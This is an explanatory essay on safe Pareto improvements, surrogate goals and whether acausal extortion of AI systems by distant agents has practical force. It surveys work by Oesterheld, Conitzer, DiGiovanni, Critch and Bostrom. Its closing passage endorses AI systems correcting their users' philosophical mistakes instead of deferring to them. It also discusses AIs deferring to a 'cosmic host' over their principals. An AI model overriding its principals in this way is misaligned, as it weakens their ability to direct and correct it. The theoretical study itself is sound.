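Each country is better off with an army whatever the other does, so by default both raise one. If both then demand the desert, they fight a war that leaves each with a payoff of −3.

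Under the new instructions, neither commission may raise an army, and each must treat conflicting demands as if they led to a result of −3, although the real result without armies is 1.

| | Real value by default | Value the commissions must use | Real value under the new instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both demand | −3, −3 | −3, −3 | 1, 1 |
| Only Aliceland demands | 2, 0 | 2, 0 | 2, 0 |
| Only Bobbesia demands | 0, 2 | 0, 2 | 0, 2 |
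| Neither demands | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The commissions face the same four pairs of numbers as before, so they should make the same demands. Each country gains 4 units if both would have demanded, and otherwise nothing changes. If each commission demanded one time in four, for example, the chance of war would be one in sixteen, and the new instructions would raise each country's average result from 0.75 to 1. Even without knowing these odds, the parliaments can see that the new instructions won't leave either country worse off.

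Each parliament has to make its instruction conditional on the other's. If Aliceland disarmed unconditionally, Bobbesia could invade and get 5 while Aliceland got −5. Each therefore tells its commission to play the new game if the other country's instruction matches, and otherwise to raise an army and demand the desert. A parliament that deviates by giving a different instruction then gets at most 0. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that conditional instructions like these can make any safe Pareto improvement an equilibrium, provided the default gives each side at least what it could secure against an opponent trying to hurt it.

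Sometimes only one side has to change its instructions. In another of their examples, two robots each choose between two projects while sharing a resource. By default, the first robot steals from the resource and the second wastes effort guarding it. The first robot's owner can forbid theft and tell her robot to choose a project as if it were still stealing. The second robot's best response is then to stop guarding, even though its own instructions haven't changed. Both owners do better whichever projects the robots choose. An AI that adopts a surrogate goal on its own also relies on a change by one side being enough.

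### Assumptions about the representatives

The argument depends on how the representatives play, and Oesterheld and Conitzer make two assumptions about this.

- Representatives never choose an action that is worse than some other action whatever the opponent does, and removing such actions from the game doesn't change how they play.
- Once those actions are gone, representatives play two games in the same way if the games differ only in the names of the actions and the scale of the payoffs.

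The Demand Game needs both assumptions. The first reduces the original game to its armed half, and under the second, the commissions will play the unarmed version the same way they would play that half.

The first assumption can fail if the representatives can make binding commitments of their own, as advanced AI systems might. The second ignores how names and context guide people's choices. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that relevant context should count as part of the game, but an unarmed quarrel differs from a war in more than name, so people may act differently in the two.

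The justification also has a gap, which Oesterheld himself later pointed out. The theorem compares the new instructions only with the default ones, not with every other instruction a principal could give. A principal who is willing to depart from the default might therefore prefer some other change.

### Honouring a simulated conflict

Another kind of safe Pareto improvement changes only what happens after bargaining fails. The parties bargain as they would have anyway, but if they can't agree, they simulate the conflict and honour the result instead of fighting. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024) give the example of two parties who hold a lottery for a territory instead of going to war over it. Each party's chance of getting the territory is its chance of winning the war. DiGiovanni mentions single combat as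 a historical precedent, though an imperfect one.

DiGiovanni and his co-authors build such arrangements from what they call renegotiation programs. Each party submits a program that can read the other's code, and the programs work as follows:

1. Each program checks whether the other also renegotiates. If not, it follows its ordinary strategy.
2. If both renegotiate, they work out what their ordinary strategies would do against each other.
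3. If the result is wasteful, each program proposes an outcome that is at least as good for both sides.
4. If the proposals match, the programs carry them out. Otherwise the original result stands.

In an example from DiGiovanni's agenda, two AI systems are negotiating over the values of a more powerful successor. One demands a 50% share for its values. The other demands 80% and will set off a doomsday device if it doesn't get it. If both systems instead use renegotiation programs, they make the same initial demands, but when these clash, both propose that each try to take over without doomsday devices, so they still fight, but far less destructively.

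None of these works applies the idea to acausal extortion, but the running example suggests how it could help. Suppose the AI gives in 40% of the time, and the distant agent agrees not to do the harm when the AI refuses. The distant agent's average gain rises from 1 unit to 4, because it no longer uses 5 units on the harm each time the AI refuses, and the principals' average loss falls from 34 units to 4. A surrogate goal also reduces the principals' average loss to 4, but leaves the distant agent's average gain at 1.

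### Why nobody has to agree on what is fair

An ordinary settlement has to specify who gets what, and a party will accept it only if it seems better than what that party expects without it. Suppose two countries each value a territory at 100 units. Each is 70% sure that it would win a war, and each would lose 10 units from the fighting whatever the outcome. Each expects 60 units from war, so both reject an equal division worth 50. But each expects 70 from letting a simulated war that it trusts to be accurate decide who gets the territory. Both therefore accept the simulation, even though they disagree about who would win and perhaps about who deserves the territory.

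*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (Sauerberg and Oesterheld, 2026) makes the same point about Chicken. If each driver expects the other to swerve, neither expects to gain from tossing a coin to decide who swerves. Asking the drivers what they expect wouldn't help, because each has a reason to claim that it expects the other to swerve. In the earlier case, the two AI systems with different standards of fairness could avoid war without either changing its standard.

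An AI that instead promised to withdraw its demand after a clash would be as easy to exploit as the cautious driver in Chicken. Simulated conflict avoids this weakness because each side still risks losing whatever it would have lost in the real conflict, except what the fighting itself would have destroyed.

Requiring an improvement to be guaranteed rules out some agreements that would benefit both players on average. Oesterheld and Conitzer describe a game in which one player usually ends up with 4 units and the other with 0, and it is unclear in advance which. If each has an even chance of winning, both average 2 units. Agreeing to take 3 units each would raise both averages, but it isn't a safe Pareto improvement, because whoever would have won 4 is worse off. No safe improvement on that game gives both players an average of 3.

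Additional kinds of commitment make safe improvements possible in more games. Sauerberg and Oesterheld let the parties choose between symbolic moves and bind themselves to act on the result, which can include paying each other. In their version of Chicken, a crash gives each driver −9, two swerves give each 3, and a lone driver who goes straight gets 5 while the other gets 1. One driver also has another action that it would normally never choose. By using that action and payments, the drivers can move every result halfway towards 5 for each of them, so a crash gives each −2 and two swerves give each 4. The game keeps its structure, so the drivers should play it as before. In tests on randomly generated games, such payments made improvements more frequent and larger.

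### Why an agent might still decline

If everyone takes part in a safe Pareto improvement, everyone does at least as well as with their original strategies. But an agent deciding whether to take part also has to consider how its choice will affect other agents' strategies. DiGiovanni's agenda identifies three risks.

*Other participants bargain harder.* When failed bargaining does less harm, participants have less reason to make concessions. This is why Clippy turned down the fallback procedure in the earlier example, and why the bandits kept their weapons. An agent that can check the other side's demands can protect itself by joining the arrangement only if those demands are the same as they would have been without it.

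An agent that refuses to take part in a safe Pareto improvement might treat others' willingness to join as a sign of weakness and demand more from them. Conditions on how participants behave don't constrain this agent, so an agent that wants to join has to believe that non-participants won't punish it for joining.

*The parties insist on different improvements.* Suppose that when Aliceland and Bobbesia both make unarmed demands, they could also resolve them by letting Aliceland annex the desert peacefully. Aliceland would prefer this version and Bobbesia the original, so they would have to bargain over which to use. Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that a party can accept whichever improvement the other side wants, as long as no further safe improvement on it is possible. In games like this one, any such improvement removes the war, so even the more compliant party gains. But if both parties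 defer to each other, they still need a rule for choosing.

### A bound on how badly bargaining can fail

DiGiovanni and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, agents avoid all three risks. In their proof, each agent chooses the program it expects to do best, based on beliefs about the other agent's program that may be mistaken.

In their example, two AI assistants are arranging a meeting between their principals. The first principal values slot 1 at 3 units and slot 2 at 1, while the second values slot 1 at 1 and slot 2 at 3. Slot 3 is worth 1 unit to each, and failing to meet is worth 0 to both. If each assistant expects the other to give way to a firm demand, each insists on its own principal's favourite slot and the meeting never happens.

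The assistants could agree to fall back on slot 3. If each program named only one fallback, the two might not match, so DiGiovanni and colleagues let each program name a set of acceptable fallbacks, which can depend on the other program's set. If the sets overlap, a shared rule picks an outcome from the overlap, chosen so that no other outcome there is better for both programs. If they don't overlap, the original result stands.

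An outcome is efficient if nobody can gain without somebody else losing. The main theorem is that agents always have programs that they consider at least as good as their alternatives and that together guarantee each agent at least the value of the efficient outcome it likes least. In the meeting example, this guaranteed minimum is 1 unit each, which is also what each principal would get by giving in completely.

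Offering this fallback is safe because it doesn't reward the second assistant for refusing slot 1. If the second assistant refuses and the two fall back on slot 3, its principal gets 1 unit, the same as under slot 1. The first assistant can therefore offer slot 3 without giving up its chance of getting slot 1. With a more generous fallback, the second assistant might do better by refusing.

The proof requires several assumptions:

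- Each agent is certain that others won't treat it worse merely for being willing to renegotiate, or for adding fallbacks of this limited kind.
- An agent that is indifferent between offering such a fallback and not offering it chooses to offer it.
- Adding outcomes that are at least as good for everyone to the overlap never makes the shared rule pick something worse for anyone.
- The agents submit their programs simultaneously, can read each other's code exactly and know each other's payoffs.

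Repeated renegotiation doesn't strengthen the guarantee. Suppose each agent believes that if it makes only tiny concessions, the other will eventually concede nearly everything. Both then make tiny concessions in every round and end up barely above the bound, however many rounds there are.

The bound suggests that a safe Pareto improvement could reduce the harm from refusing extortion without giving the AI a reason to refuse more often. This uncomfortable implication is an inference and not a result in the paper. In the running example, efficient outcomes range from no payment to a payment of 10 units, so the bound is 0 for the distant agent and −10 for the principals. After a refusal, the AI could waste 10 units and the distant agent could do no harm. The principals would then lose 10 units instead of 50, but they would lose the same amount if the AI paid.

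But the protection is strong only when the threatened harm is worse for the principals than losing everything the AI controls. If the AI could hand over all of it, worth 100 units to the principals, that outcome would also be efficient. The principals' bound would then be −100, which is worse than the 50 units of harm, so the theorem would not guarantee them any improvement.

### Keeping demands independent of the arrangement

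An agent that expects a safe Pareto improvement to make failed bargaining less harmful might demand more from the start. Everyone would still be better off than if the agent made those higher demands without the improvement, but not necessarily better off than under the demands it would otherwise have made. DiGiovanni tentatively proposes two ways to state what the other side should insist on.

*Participation independence* means an agent makes the same demands it would have made if the other side had not taken part. *Foreknowledge independence* means it makes the same demands it would have made if it had known, before setting them, that the other side would not take part.

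An agent can satisfy participation independence but not foreknowledge independence. Suppose it demands 60% of a resource whether or not the other side joins the arrangement, but would have demanded only 50% if it had known in advance that the other side would stay out. Participation independence holds because the agent's demand doesn't depend on the other side's decision. Foreknowledge independence fails because the agent demanded more in the hope that the arrangement would soften any conflict. If the other side stays out and demands 50%, the demands add up to 110%, and the two sides have a real conflict that the agent's higher demand helped to cause.

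Participation independence holds automatically in the simultaneous setting that DiGiovanni and colleagues studied, because the agents choose their programs without influencing each other and a renegotiation program keeps its ordinary demand. Whether agents also need foreknowledge independence is an open question. Foreknowledge independence would be harder to achieve, since it applies to everything that shaped the demand, including decisions developers made years earlier because they expected such an arrangement.

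Extortion shows why participation independence matters. An AI that gives in only 20% of the time would normally deter the distant agent, which would lose an average of 2 units by threatening it. If the agent no longer had to do the harm after a refusal, it would instead gain an average of 2 units. The principals, who would otherwise have faced no threat, would lose an average of 2 units, or 10 if the fallback were to waste the payment. This violates participation independence because the distant agent would not have made the demand if the AI had stayed out of the arrangement. The AI should therefore offer the arrangement only to agents that would have threatened it anyway.

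### How early AI systems could rule these arrangements out

Safe Pareto improvements benefit everyone who uses them, so capable AI systems might adopt them unprompted. DiGiovanni thinks this is likely, but not overwhelmingly so, because early AI systems or their developers could make them impossible before anyone wants to use them.

One way is to remove the incentive, for example by letting an AI lock in its demands before it has a surrogate goal. Waiting could also backfire. If it is harder to persuade an agent to join after someone else has committed, a developer that delays may make its AI the second mover.

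The other way is to remove the ability. An AI might bind a successor to demand a fixed share and punish any refusal, with no exception for a less harmful kind of conflict. A ban on changing an AI's values could have the same effect, as noted in the discussion of surrogate goals. Either mistake could come from good intentions and an ordinary policy, because a simple, unconditional commitment can look more credible than one with exceptions, and a strict rule against value changes can look safer.

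DiGiovanni proposes testing whether current models recommend irreversible commitments without considering alternatives, or reject a safe Pareto improvement because they misunderstand the other side's incentives. The Center on Long-Term Risk also wants to compile a checklist of risk factors for developers and to prepare AI systems to help with the theory. DiGiovanni acknowledges that clear failures may be rare and that evidence from current models may not carry over to later ones. He also warns that attempts to correct failures could have large, harmful side effects, which is one reason he focuses on narrow errors instead of trying to change how models bargain in general.

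Some of the theory also needs repair. The 2024 program offers its fallback to any agent that uses the same general procedure, even one that has become more aggressive. This leaves it open to exploitation. DiGiovanni expects that making the offer conditional would fix this, but says the formal details still need checking. He also notes that agents might judge each other by crude signs, such as whether they use safe Pareto improvements. That would undermine the assumption that nobody punishes an agent for being willing to join.

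### Agents without contact

The published theorems assume that agents can read each other's instructions or code. Modelling each other might be enough for an AI and a distant agent, but that is an inference the theorems don't prove.

Renegotiation programs exchange no messages. Each needs only the other's code, so a perfect model of that code would work as well as a copy sent by the other side. With an imperfect model, the distant agent has to judge whether the AI would really keep giving in 40% of the time once refusal had become harmless. The agent gains 4 units on average if the AI would do so, and nothing if the AI would never give in. Opting out and making an ordinary threat gains it 1 unit, so it should join if it is more than 25% confident that the AI would keep giving in at that rate, which is a fairly low threshold. The AI has some reason to trust the agent not to do the harm after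 a refusal, because the agent would lose 5 units and gain nothing, unless it is spiteful or has already bound itself to carry out the threat.

*Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2025) studies improvements that rest on commitments the parties can verify afterwards. Modelling a distant agent can't replace that verification, because an AI will never see whether the agent kept its word. Better models also carry a risk. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Individually incentivized safe Pareto improvements in open-source bargaining* points out that transparency may make aggressive commitments more credible and so more attractive.

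A good model of the distant agent might be as useful as direct inspection for checking its counterfactual behaviour. An AI that could run a faithful model of the agent could change one input, so that the AI declines the arrangement, and see whether the agent still makes a threat. A rough model of what the agent probably values would not show this. Foreknowledge independence is even harder to check, because the distant agent would have to work out what the AI's developers would have done if they had never expected such an arrangement. DiGiovanni suggests that a surrogate goal might make some of this unnecessary, since other parties could check the goal itself instead of the AI's hypothetical behaviour. If so, a distant agent would also have less to model.

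The hardest condition to meet by modelling alone is that both agents choose the same improvement. DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that agents have no reason to disagree about the rule for picking from their overlapping sets, because they can adjust the sets to get the same result under any rule. But they still have to use the same rule, and the argument relies on a procedure in which one agent announces a rule and the others accept it in turn. An AI and a distant agent can't make announcements to each other. A simulated war has a similar problem, since both sides must run the same simulation and accept the same random draw. They might take the draw from a mathematical fact such as a digit of pi, but each would have to guess which digit the other had chosen.

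Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest that in a symmetrical game the symmetrical improvement is the natural choice. Extortion isn't symmetrical, and it has at least two natural fallbacks. The AI might propose that nobody does anything after a refusal. The distant agent might accept only a fallback in which the AI wastes the 10 units, because otherwise the AI's principals would lose nothing when it refused. If each insists on its own fallback, the proposals don't match and the agent does the harm. The AI could defer to the distant agent's choice, but it would then have to destroy 10 units of its principals' resources based on a model it can't check, for the benefit of an agent that may not exist.

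## Whether threats from distant agents have practical force

Every defence described so far has a drawback, even if it is only that the AI loses acausal trades by refusing to deal with distant agents. These drawbacks are worth accepting only if such agents might make threats. Many people who have thought about acausal extortion doubt that they would, for largely independent reasons.

### Carrying out a threat gains nothing

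By the time a threatener could carry out its threat, the target has already acted. Carrying it out would use up resources without changing what the target did, so a threatener that follows causal decision theory (CDT) won't do it, and a target with a good model of that threatener will know this. *Roko's basilisk* reproduces a 2014 statement in which Yudkowsky called this the most blatant obstacle to the basilisk.

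He did not think this objection settled the matter. Causal decision theory also tells an agent to defect against its own copy, and he pointed out that most theories that avoid this result cast doubt on the objection. If an agent can rationally keep its side of a bargain with someone it will never meet, it can also rationally carry out a threat against them. Such an agent spends 5 units on the harm because it judged beforehand that a policy of punishing refusal was worthwhile.

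It is unclear how many agents would adopt such a policy. The LessWrong user Tailcalled argues that an agent that starts out with CDT has reason to change itself only for deals that begin after the change, the same limit that appears in retro blackmail, so it would never come to threaten an AI that it can't physically influence. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a LessWrong post, replies that one-boxers get rich in Newcomb's problem even though the prediction is in the past. But that is a reason only for agents that already take the link between their choice and the prediction into account. The threatener must therefore have had a suitable decision procedure from the start, or acquired one by accident.

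Simulation does not remove this requirement. A commenter on *If we're in a sim, it's being used for acausal trade* notes that simulation-based trade is possible even with CDT. This is true of an AI that thinks it may be inside the simulation, but a distant agent that follows CDT still has no reason to run the simulation, because nothing it does there can affect the real AI.

Yudkowsky's second obstacle is bluffing. A threatener would most like to have its threat believed without ever carrying it out. Suppose the AI gives in to genuine threats 40% of the time. A committed distant agent then gains 1 unit on average, as before. A bluffer that the AI can't distinguish from a committed agent gains 4 units on average, because it never uses resources to inflict the harm. If the AI detects a fraction *d* of bluffs and never gives in to those, bluffing gains 4 × (1 − *d*) units on average, so a real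 commitment is better only when *d* is above three quarters.

An AI with only a rough model of distant agents should therefore expect most of their threats to be bluffs. In the running example, it has no reason to comply unless it thinks a threat is more than 20% likely to be genuine. The objection is weakest when the threatener chooses by policy, the AI can verify this, and the threatener expects enough AIs to comply.

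*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* suggests that the threatener could also reduce its losses by carrying out its threat in only a small, randomly chosen share of the universes where it exists. In the running example, the AI complies if the harm is more than 20% likely, so the threatener needs to carry out only slightly more than a fifth of its threats. It then loses about 1 unit per refusal on average instead of 5, and the threat becomes worthwhile when the chance of compliance is above about 9% instead of 33%.

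### Picking out one AI among many

A distant agent can't look up which of the enormous number of possible AIs exist. It has to work this out from physics, evolution and whatever it knows about how civilisations develop.

The most detailed debate about this problem concerned a benevolent scheme. Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, argues that civilisations that survive the arrival of advanced AI could protect those that don't. The survivors would simulate AIs that have just taken over a planet and reward any that spared the inhabitants. An AI that had really taken over could not tell whether it was in one of these simulations. If sparing the inhabitants would gain it ten planets in a simulation but lose it one in reality, it might consider that a good bet.

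The AI researcher Nate Soares objected that the survivors would not know which AIs to simulate. If their picture of which AIs arise is *N* bits more uncertain than the truth, they simulate any particular AI about once in 2^*N* attempts, which is one in 1,024 for 10 bits and less than one in 10^30 for 100 bits. What they can offer that AI shrinks by the same factor. He compared the task to describing a gas that has spread out from the corner of a box. Finding an arrangement of the particles that would return to the corner if time ran backwards is vastly harder than describing a typical one.

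Matolcsi replied that the AI is just as ignorant, because it doesn't know whether its planet's gravity or its creator's name is more typical of real worlds or simulated ones. It therefore can't use these details to work out which it is in. If half of all civilisations survive and each survivor runs two simulations, there are two simulated AIs for every real one, so the AI should assign a two-thirds probability to being in a simulation. Soares answered that an AI should favour the simplest explanation of what it observes, and that being in one particular simulation takes *N* more bits to describe than being in the real world, but neither persuaded the other.

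Soares's argument weakens the case for threats aimed at one AI. Suppose a distant agent knows that one of 1,024 equally likely AIs exists, and threatens each of them separately. Only the AI that exists can give the agent what it wants. But the agent must carry out the threatened harm for every AI that would have refused, including those that don't exist, so the threats are worth making only if more than 99.8% of the AIs would comply.

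A distant agent can avoid the problem by threatening a whole class of AIs, because it then doesn't need to know who any of them are. It only needs to estimate how many AIs care about suffering and what share of them would refuse. It can then do 50 units of harm for each refusal it expects, and its threshold is back to one third.

If the harm depends on an estimate for the whole class, a single AI's payment doesn't affect it. A CDT agent that is sure of its own situation would therefore keep its 10 units. An EDT or updateless AI would pay only if it thought its choice was correlated with the choices of many others.

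AIs that do think this way might also add up what they are all giving up. Suppose the distant agent tries to save resources by threatening 20 AIs with the same 50 units of harm and demanding 10 units from each. If the AIs have the same impartial values, each counts the others' losses too, and together they would give up 200 units to prevent a loss of 50, so they would do better to refuse. The shared threat works only if each AI cares about the suffering but not about what the others lose, or if the agent threatens more harm, which would take more resources to carry out.

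### Rival agents and opposite demands

An AI that worries about one possible threatener should also worry about that threatener's rivals. The LessWrong user Interstice raised this point about Roko's basilisk, arguing that so many AIs might compete for influence over people that nobody could sensibly choose which one to obey, and that each would have a reason to punish those who obeyed a rival.

Let *a* be the probability that some agent will do 50 units of harm unless the AI pays 10 units, and *b* the probability that another will do 50 units of harm if the AI does pay. Paying prevents an expected 50 × (*a* − *b*) units of harm, so it is worthwhile only if *a* exceeds *b* by more than 20 percentage points. The AI can therefore refuse even if *a* is somewhat higher than *b*, but the difference it can ignore shrinks as the threatened harm grows. If each agent threatened 10,000 units of harm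 and the payment were still 10 units, a difference of more than 0.1 percentage points would make paying worthwhile.

For large threats, the argument therefore assumes that for every agent that makes a demand, another agent that is almost exactly as likely and as powerful demands the opposite. This is doubtful, because an AI that maximises paperclips seems more likely to be built, if only by accident, than one that minimises them. Agents with very different goals also want many of the same things, such as matter and energy, so their demands may reinforce one another. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* adds that agents able to compete acausally should also be able to cooperate acausally, and so could agree on a joint demand.

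Most rivals would want different things rather than opposite things, so their demands could conflict without cancelling out. Suppose two agents each threaten 50 units of harm unless they get the same 10 units of the AI's resources. The AI loses 60 units if it pays one of them and 100 if it pays neither, so it still does better by paying. Competition does make the threats less attractive to make. With two equally strong rivals, each can expect payment half the time, which is still above the one third it needs for the threat to be worthwhile. With four, each can expect payment only a quarter of the time, so none has a reason to make the threat.

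The argument is more convincing when it relies on ignorance instead of symmetry. An AI that has no idea what any distant agent wants cannot comply, however likely it thinks a threat is. People are in this position, and a thorough AI might start there too. But it might not stay there, because learning which goals are common would help it infer which demands are common.

### Pascal's mugging and very small chances

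Sceptics often dismiss acausal extortion as a form of *Pascal's mugging*, a problem that Yudkowsky named in 2007. In a later dialogue by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, a mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks Blaise Pascal for his wallet and promises to return the next day with twice the money. Pascal doesn't believe him, so the mugger raises the promised reward until even a minute chance that he is honest seems to justify the deal. Pascal gives in when the mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days of life. In one of Yudkowsky's versions, the mugger threatens to kill an astronomical number of simulated people unless he gets five dollars.

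An AI that multiplies the size of a harm by its probability could fall for Pascal's mugging without a mugger, because it can think up the threats itself. If it assigns a threat a one in a million chance of being real, it will give up 10 units of value to avert any harm above 10 million units.

One remedy is to limit how bad the AI can consider any outcome. If no outcome counted as a loss of more than 1,000 units, and complying with a threat meant losing 10, the AI would ignore any threat it thought less than 1% likely to be real. But outcomes near the limit would all look about equally bad to the AI, so it would do little to stop a catastrophe from becoming a thousand times larger. If its principals thought the larger catastrophe was much worse, the AI would not share their values.

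The AI could instead ignore all chances below some threshold, such as one in 10,000. It would then ignore 1,000 independent dangers that each have a one in 20,000 chance of happening, even though the chance that at least one of them happens is about 5%. Its decisions would also depend on how it grouped the possibilities. It might ignore the threat from each particular distant agent, yet take seriously the possibility that some distant agent will punish it.

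The economist Robin Hanson proposed a third remedy. An agent should consider it improbable that it, out of everyone, can affect a vast number of others, and more improbable the more others there are. Yudkowsky replied that such an agent would have to reject theories on which it had that much influence, even when the evidence for them would otherwise look overwhelming.

None of these remedies deals with moderate threats. In the running example, the harm is 50 units and the AI gives in only if the harm is more than 20% likely, so the loss isn't extreme and the probability isn't tiny. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* similarly argues that it is unfair to compare Roko's basilisk to Pascal's mugging, because people have ordinary reasons to expect that somebody will build a superintelligent AI on this planet. There is no such evidence for a distant agent. If the universe is large enough, such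 an agent probably exists somewhere, but its existence doesn't make it likely to have threatened this AI.

Small probabilities give the AI some protection, because a distant agent that means to carry out its threat has to use real resources, and the less the AI believes the threat, the larger it must be. The mugger, by contrast, can promise more without using any resources. The table assumes, as before, that the agent wants 10 units and uses 1 unit of resources for every 10 units of harm.

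| Chance the AI gives to the threat being real | Harm above which the AI pays | What that harm would cost the distant agent | Chance of compliance above which the threat is worth making |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 10 units | 1 unit | 9% |
| 10% | 100 units | 10 units | 50% |
| 1% | 1,000 units | 100 units | 91% |
| 0.1% | 10,000 units | 1,000 units | 99% |
| One in a million | 10 million units | 1 million units | 99.999% |

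A rational agent would hardly ever risk a million units to gain 10. An AI that considers the threatener's incentives can therefore dismiss most huge, improbable threats without limiting its values or ignoring small probabilities. The exception is a threat that many targets share. If the agent used one harm of 10 million units to threaten a million AIs at once, it could collect from all of them, and its threshold would fall back to 9%. As explained above, AIs with the same impartial values would have a good reason to refuse that demand, but AIs with little else in common might not.

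### Few targets give in

Some LessWrong users argue that acausal extortion works only on people who spend a lot of time working out who might want to extort them and then devote resources to obeying. Few people do this, so there is little to gain from threatening anyone. They concede that this is no comfort to somebody who insists on reasoning and obeying this way.

The evidence about people is thin but supports the premise. According to *Worrying less about acausal extortion*, LessWrong's moderators hear roughly once a month from a new user worried about such threats, while its author knows around a hundred people who take acausal trade seriously and aren't worried. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* takes some people's lasting, deep distress as a sign that the threat could benefit whoever makes it, but people can be disturbed by a threat without obeying it.

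In the earlier notation, a target infers the threat with probability *r* and then complies with probability *s*. A distant agent that punishes everyone who fails to comply needs *rs* to exceed one third. If only 2% of people worked out a specific threat, it would fail even if all of them obeyed. An AI that reasons thoroughly about other agents has an *r* close to 1, so whether the threat works depends on *s*. Thoroughness might lower *s*, since the AI could find good reasons to refuse, but it may infer the threat before it finds them.

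This argument is also in tension with the one about targeting. As explained earlier, a distant agent that can't tell AIs apart threatens none of them if fewer than a third would give in, so the AIs that would refuse protect the rest. An agent that models AIs better threatens only those that would give in. Those AIs are therefore safe only as long as distant agents model them poorly.

It is also unclear whether the AIs that give in would be a minority. Copies of one AI model reason in much the same way, whereas people differ in how they react to a strange argument. If a few developers supplied most of a civilisation's AI systems, those systems might nearly all refuse or nearly all give in.

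### Rules among distant agents

Powerful agents might have agreed not to extort anyone, because extortion is wasteful for them as a group. If a target gives in 40% of the time, the threatener in the running example gains 1 unit on average and the target's principals lose 34. Agents that didn't know which side they would be on would all prefer a rule against extortion.

Andrew Critch argues in *acausal normalcy* that rules of this kind matter more than bargains between two parties. An agent reasoning about distant civilisations does better to ask what most of them would value, since many could then reward it at once, than to look for a single trading partner. Each civilisation also has some influence over what the others will tolerate, because it can refuse certain kinds of trade. Critch compares this reasoning to moral philosophy. An agent supports a rule if it concludes that others who reflected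 on the rule would support it too. Like the proofs behind acausal cooperation, this reasoning can reach a conclusion without an infinite regress.

He expects the most widely shared rules to concern boundaries, such as a person's skin, a firewall or a national border, which others should cross only with consent. He also thinks civilisations should get consent before filling one another's surroundings with copies of themselves. These rules might not forbid extortion, because the distant agent in the running example never enters the AI's region and does all the harm in its own. The agent does violate the boundaries of the beings it creates and hurts, so the rules would forbid this only if they protected those beings too. A commenter mentions a more direct rule, under which agents agree not to bring about the outcomes that others value least.

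Enforcing such a rule might require only a small penalty. At 40% compliance, the distant agent expects to gain only 1 unit from its threat, so other agents could deter it by withholding trade worth slightly more than that. If the AI always gave in, they would have to withhold trade worth more than 10 units. They can't observe the extortion, so in either case they would need to detect it by modelling the threatener.

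Wei Dai asked Critch why distant civilisations would develop rules when they could instead merge their values into a single set of goals. Critch answered that merging is risky because a partner might have exaggerated its preferences to get a larger share, and agents would need rules to guard against this. Dai also raised an objection that is harder to answer: if civilisations often lose control of their AI systems, most distant agents may be unaligned AIs. An AI that cares only about paperclips is difficult to threaten with suffering, so it could expect to make threats more often than it receives them, and might see no advantage in a ban on threats.

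The rules might also not protect everyone. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans* suggests that they could cover only minds that can take part in acausal reasoning, which would exclude humans. An advanced AI might be protected even if its principals were not. Critch himself notes that people often break even widely accepted norms, and he strongly suspects that AI systems would not automatically discover and obey acausal ones.

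*AI Creation and the Cosmic Host* (Bostrom 2024, draft) presents a similar picture. The *cosmic host* is the entity or group of entities whose preferences and agreements dominate at the largest scale. It might consist of ancient civilisations, superintelligent AIs, the operators of a simulation that contains us, or a god. Bostrom thinks it probably exists, because there are several independent ways that it could. The universe may be infinite, there may be many universes, or we may be in a simulation. The host's members might share norms because advanced minds tend to converge on the same values, or because they model one another and coordinate. Even members in conflict could want a common rule, as two countries at war may both want an arbitrator to make them stop.

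A host that enforced a norm against extortion would be good protection. But nobody knows which norms it would have, and Bostrom allows for anything from a unified host to one whose members work against each other. He thinks the host could influence places beyond its reach by acting on things that distant agents care about, and making its actions depend on its model of how those agents behave. Acausal extortion uses the same mechanism. If the host punished an AI for breaking its norms, the AI would face the problem of the baseline again. The punishment would be extortion if the host wanted it only to get obedience.

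Bostrom advises people to build superintelligence that respects the host's norms, for both moral and prudential reasons. He expects superintelligence to greatly increase the host's influence here, because it could work out what the host wants and would have the power to act on it. An AI fully aligned with the host would shut itself down if it concluded that the host preferred it not to exist. To principals who wanted the AI to serve them, that would look much like giving in to a threat. An AI that expects distant agents to keep order may therefore be more willing to defer to them, and easier for an impostor to exploit.

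### Empty threats and threats that an AI should ignore

Some of these arguments imply that distant agents would not do the harm, while others imply only that the AI should not let the possibility of harm influence it.

| Argument | What it would show | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| No follow-through | The harm would not happen | How threateners make decisions, and whether targets can detect bluffs |
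| Targeting | Nobody is threatening this AI in particular | How well distant agents can model it, and whether they threaten whole classes |
| Few give in | Threats are rare | How other possible targets behave |
| Rules against extortion | Threats are rare | What powerful agents have agreed on, and whether they enforce it |
| Opposite demands | The AI has no reason to prefer paying | The AI's estimate of who wants what |
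| Small probabilities | The AI should not act on the threat | How the AI handles extreme stakes and small chances |

The last two arguments protect the principals only if the AI accepts those arguments. An AI that overestimated one agent's importance, or that multiplied enormous harms by tiny probabilities without further thought, would give in even if both arguments were sound. If an AI ignored a real threat, its principals could still lose the 50 units.

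The first four arguments concern the world outside the AI, so if they are correct, the principals won't lose the 50 units. They can still lose the 10 units if the AI mistakes an empty threat for a real one. This mistake could also help make such threats real. A distant agent has no reason to threaten AIs that recognise empty threats, but if it foresees that more than a third of its targets will give in, it gains by committing itself to the harm. The claim that few targets give in would then be false, and the argument about follow-through would be weaker.

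For this reason, the commenter on *Worrying less about acausal extortion* who feared what might happen once advanced AI exists hopes that AI systems will have not only good values but also philosophical competence that keeps pace with their other abilities. They could then correct their users' philosophical mistakes instead of deferring to them.
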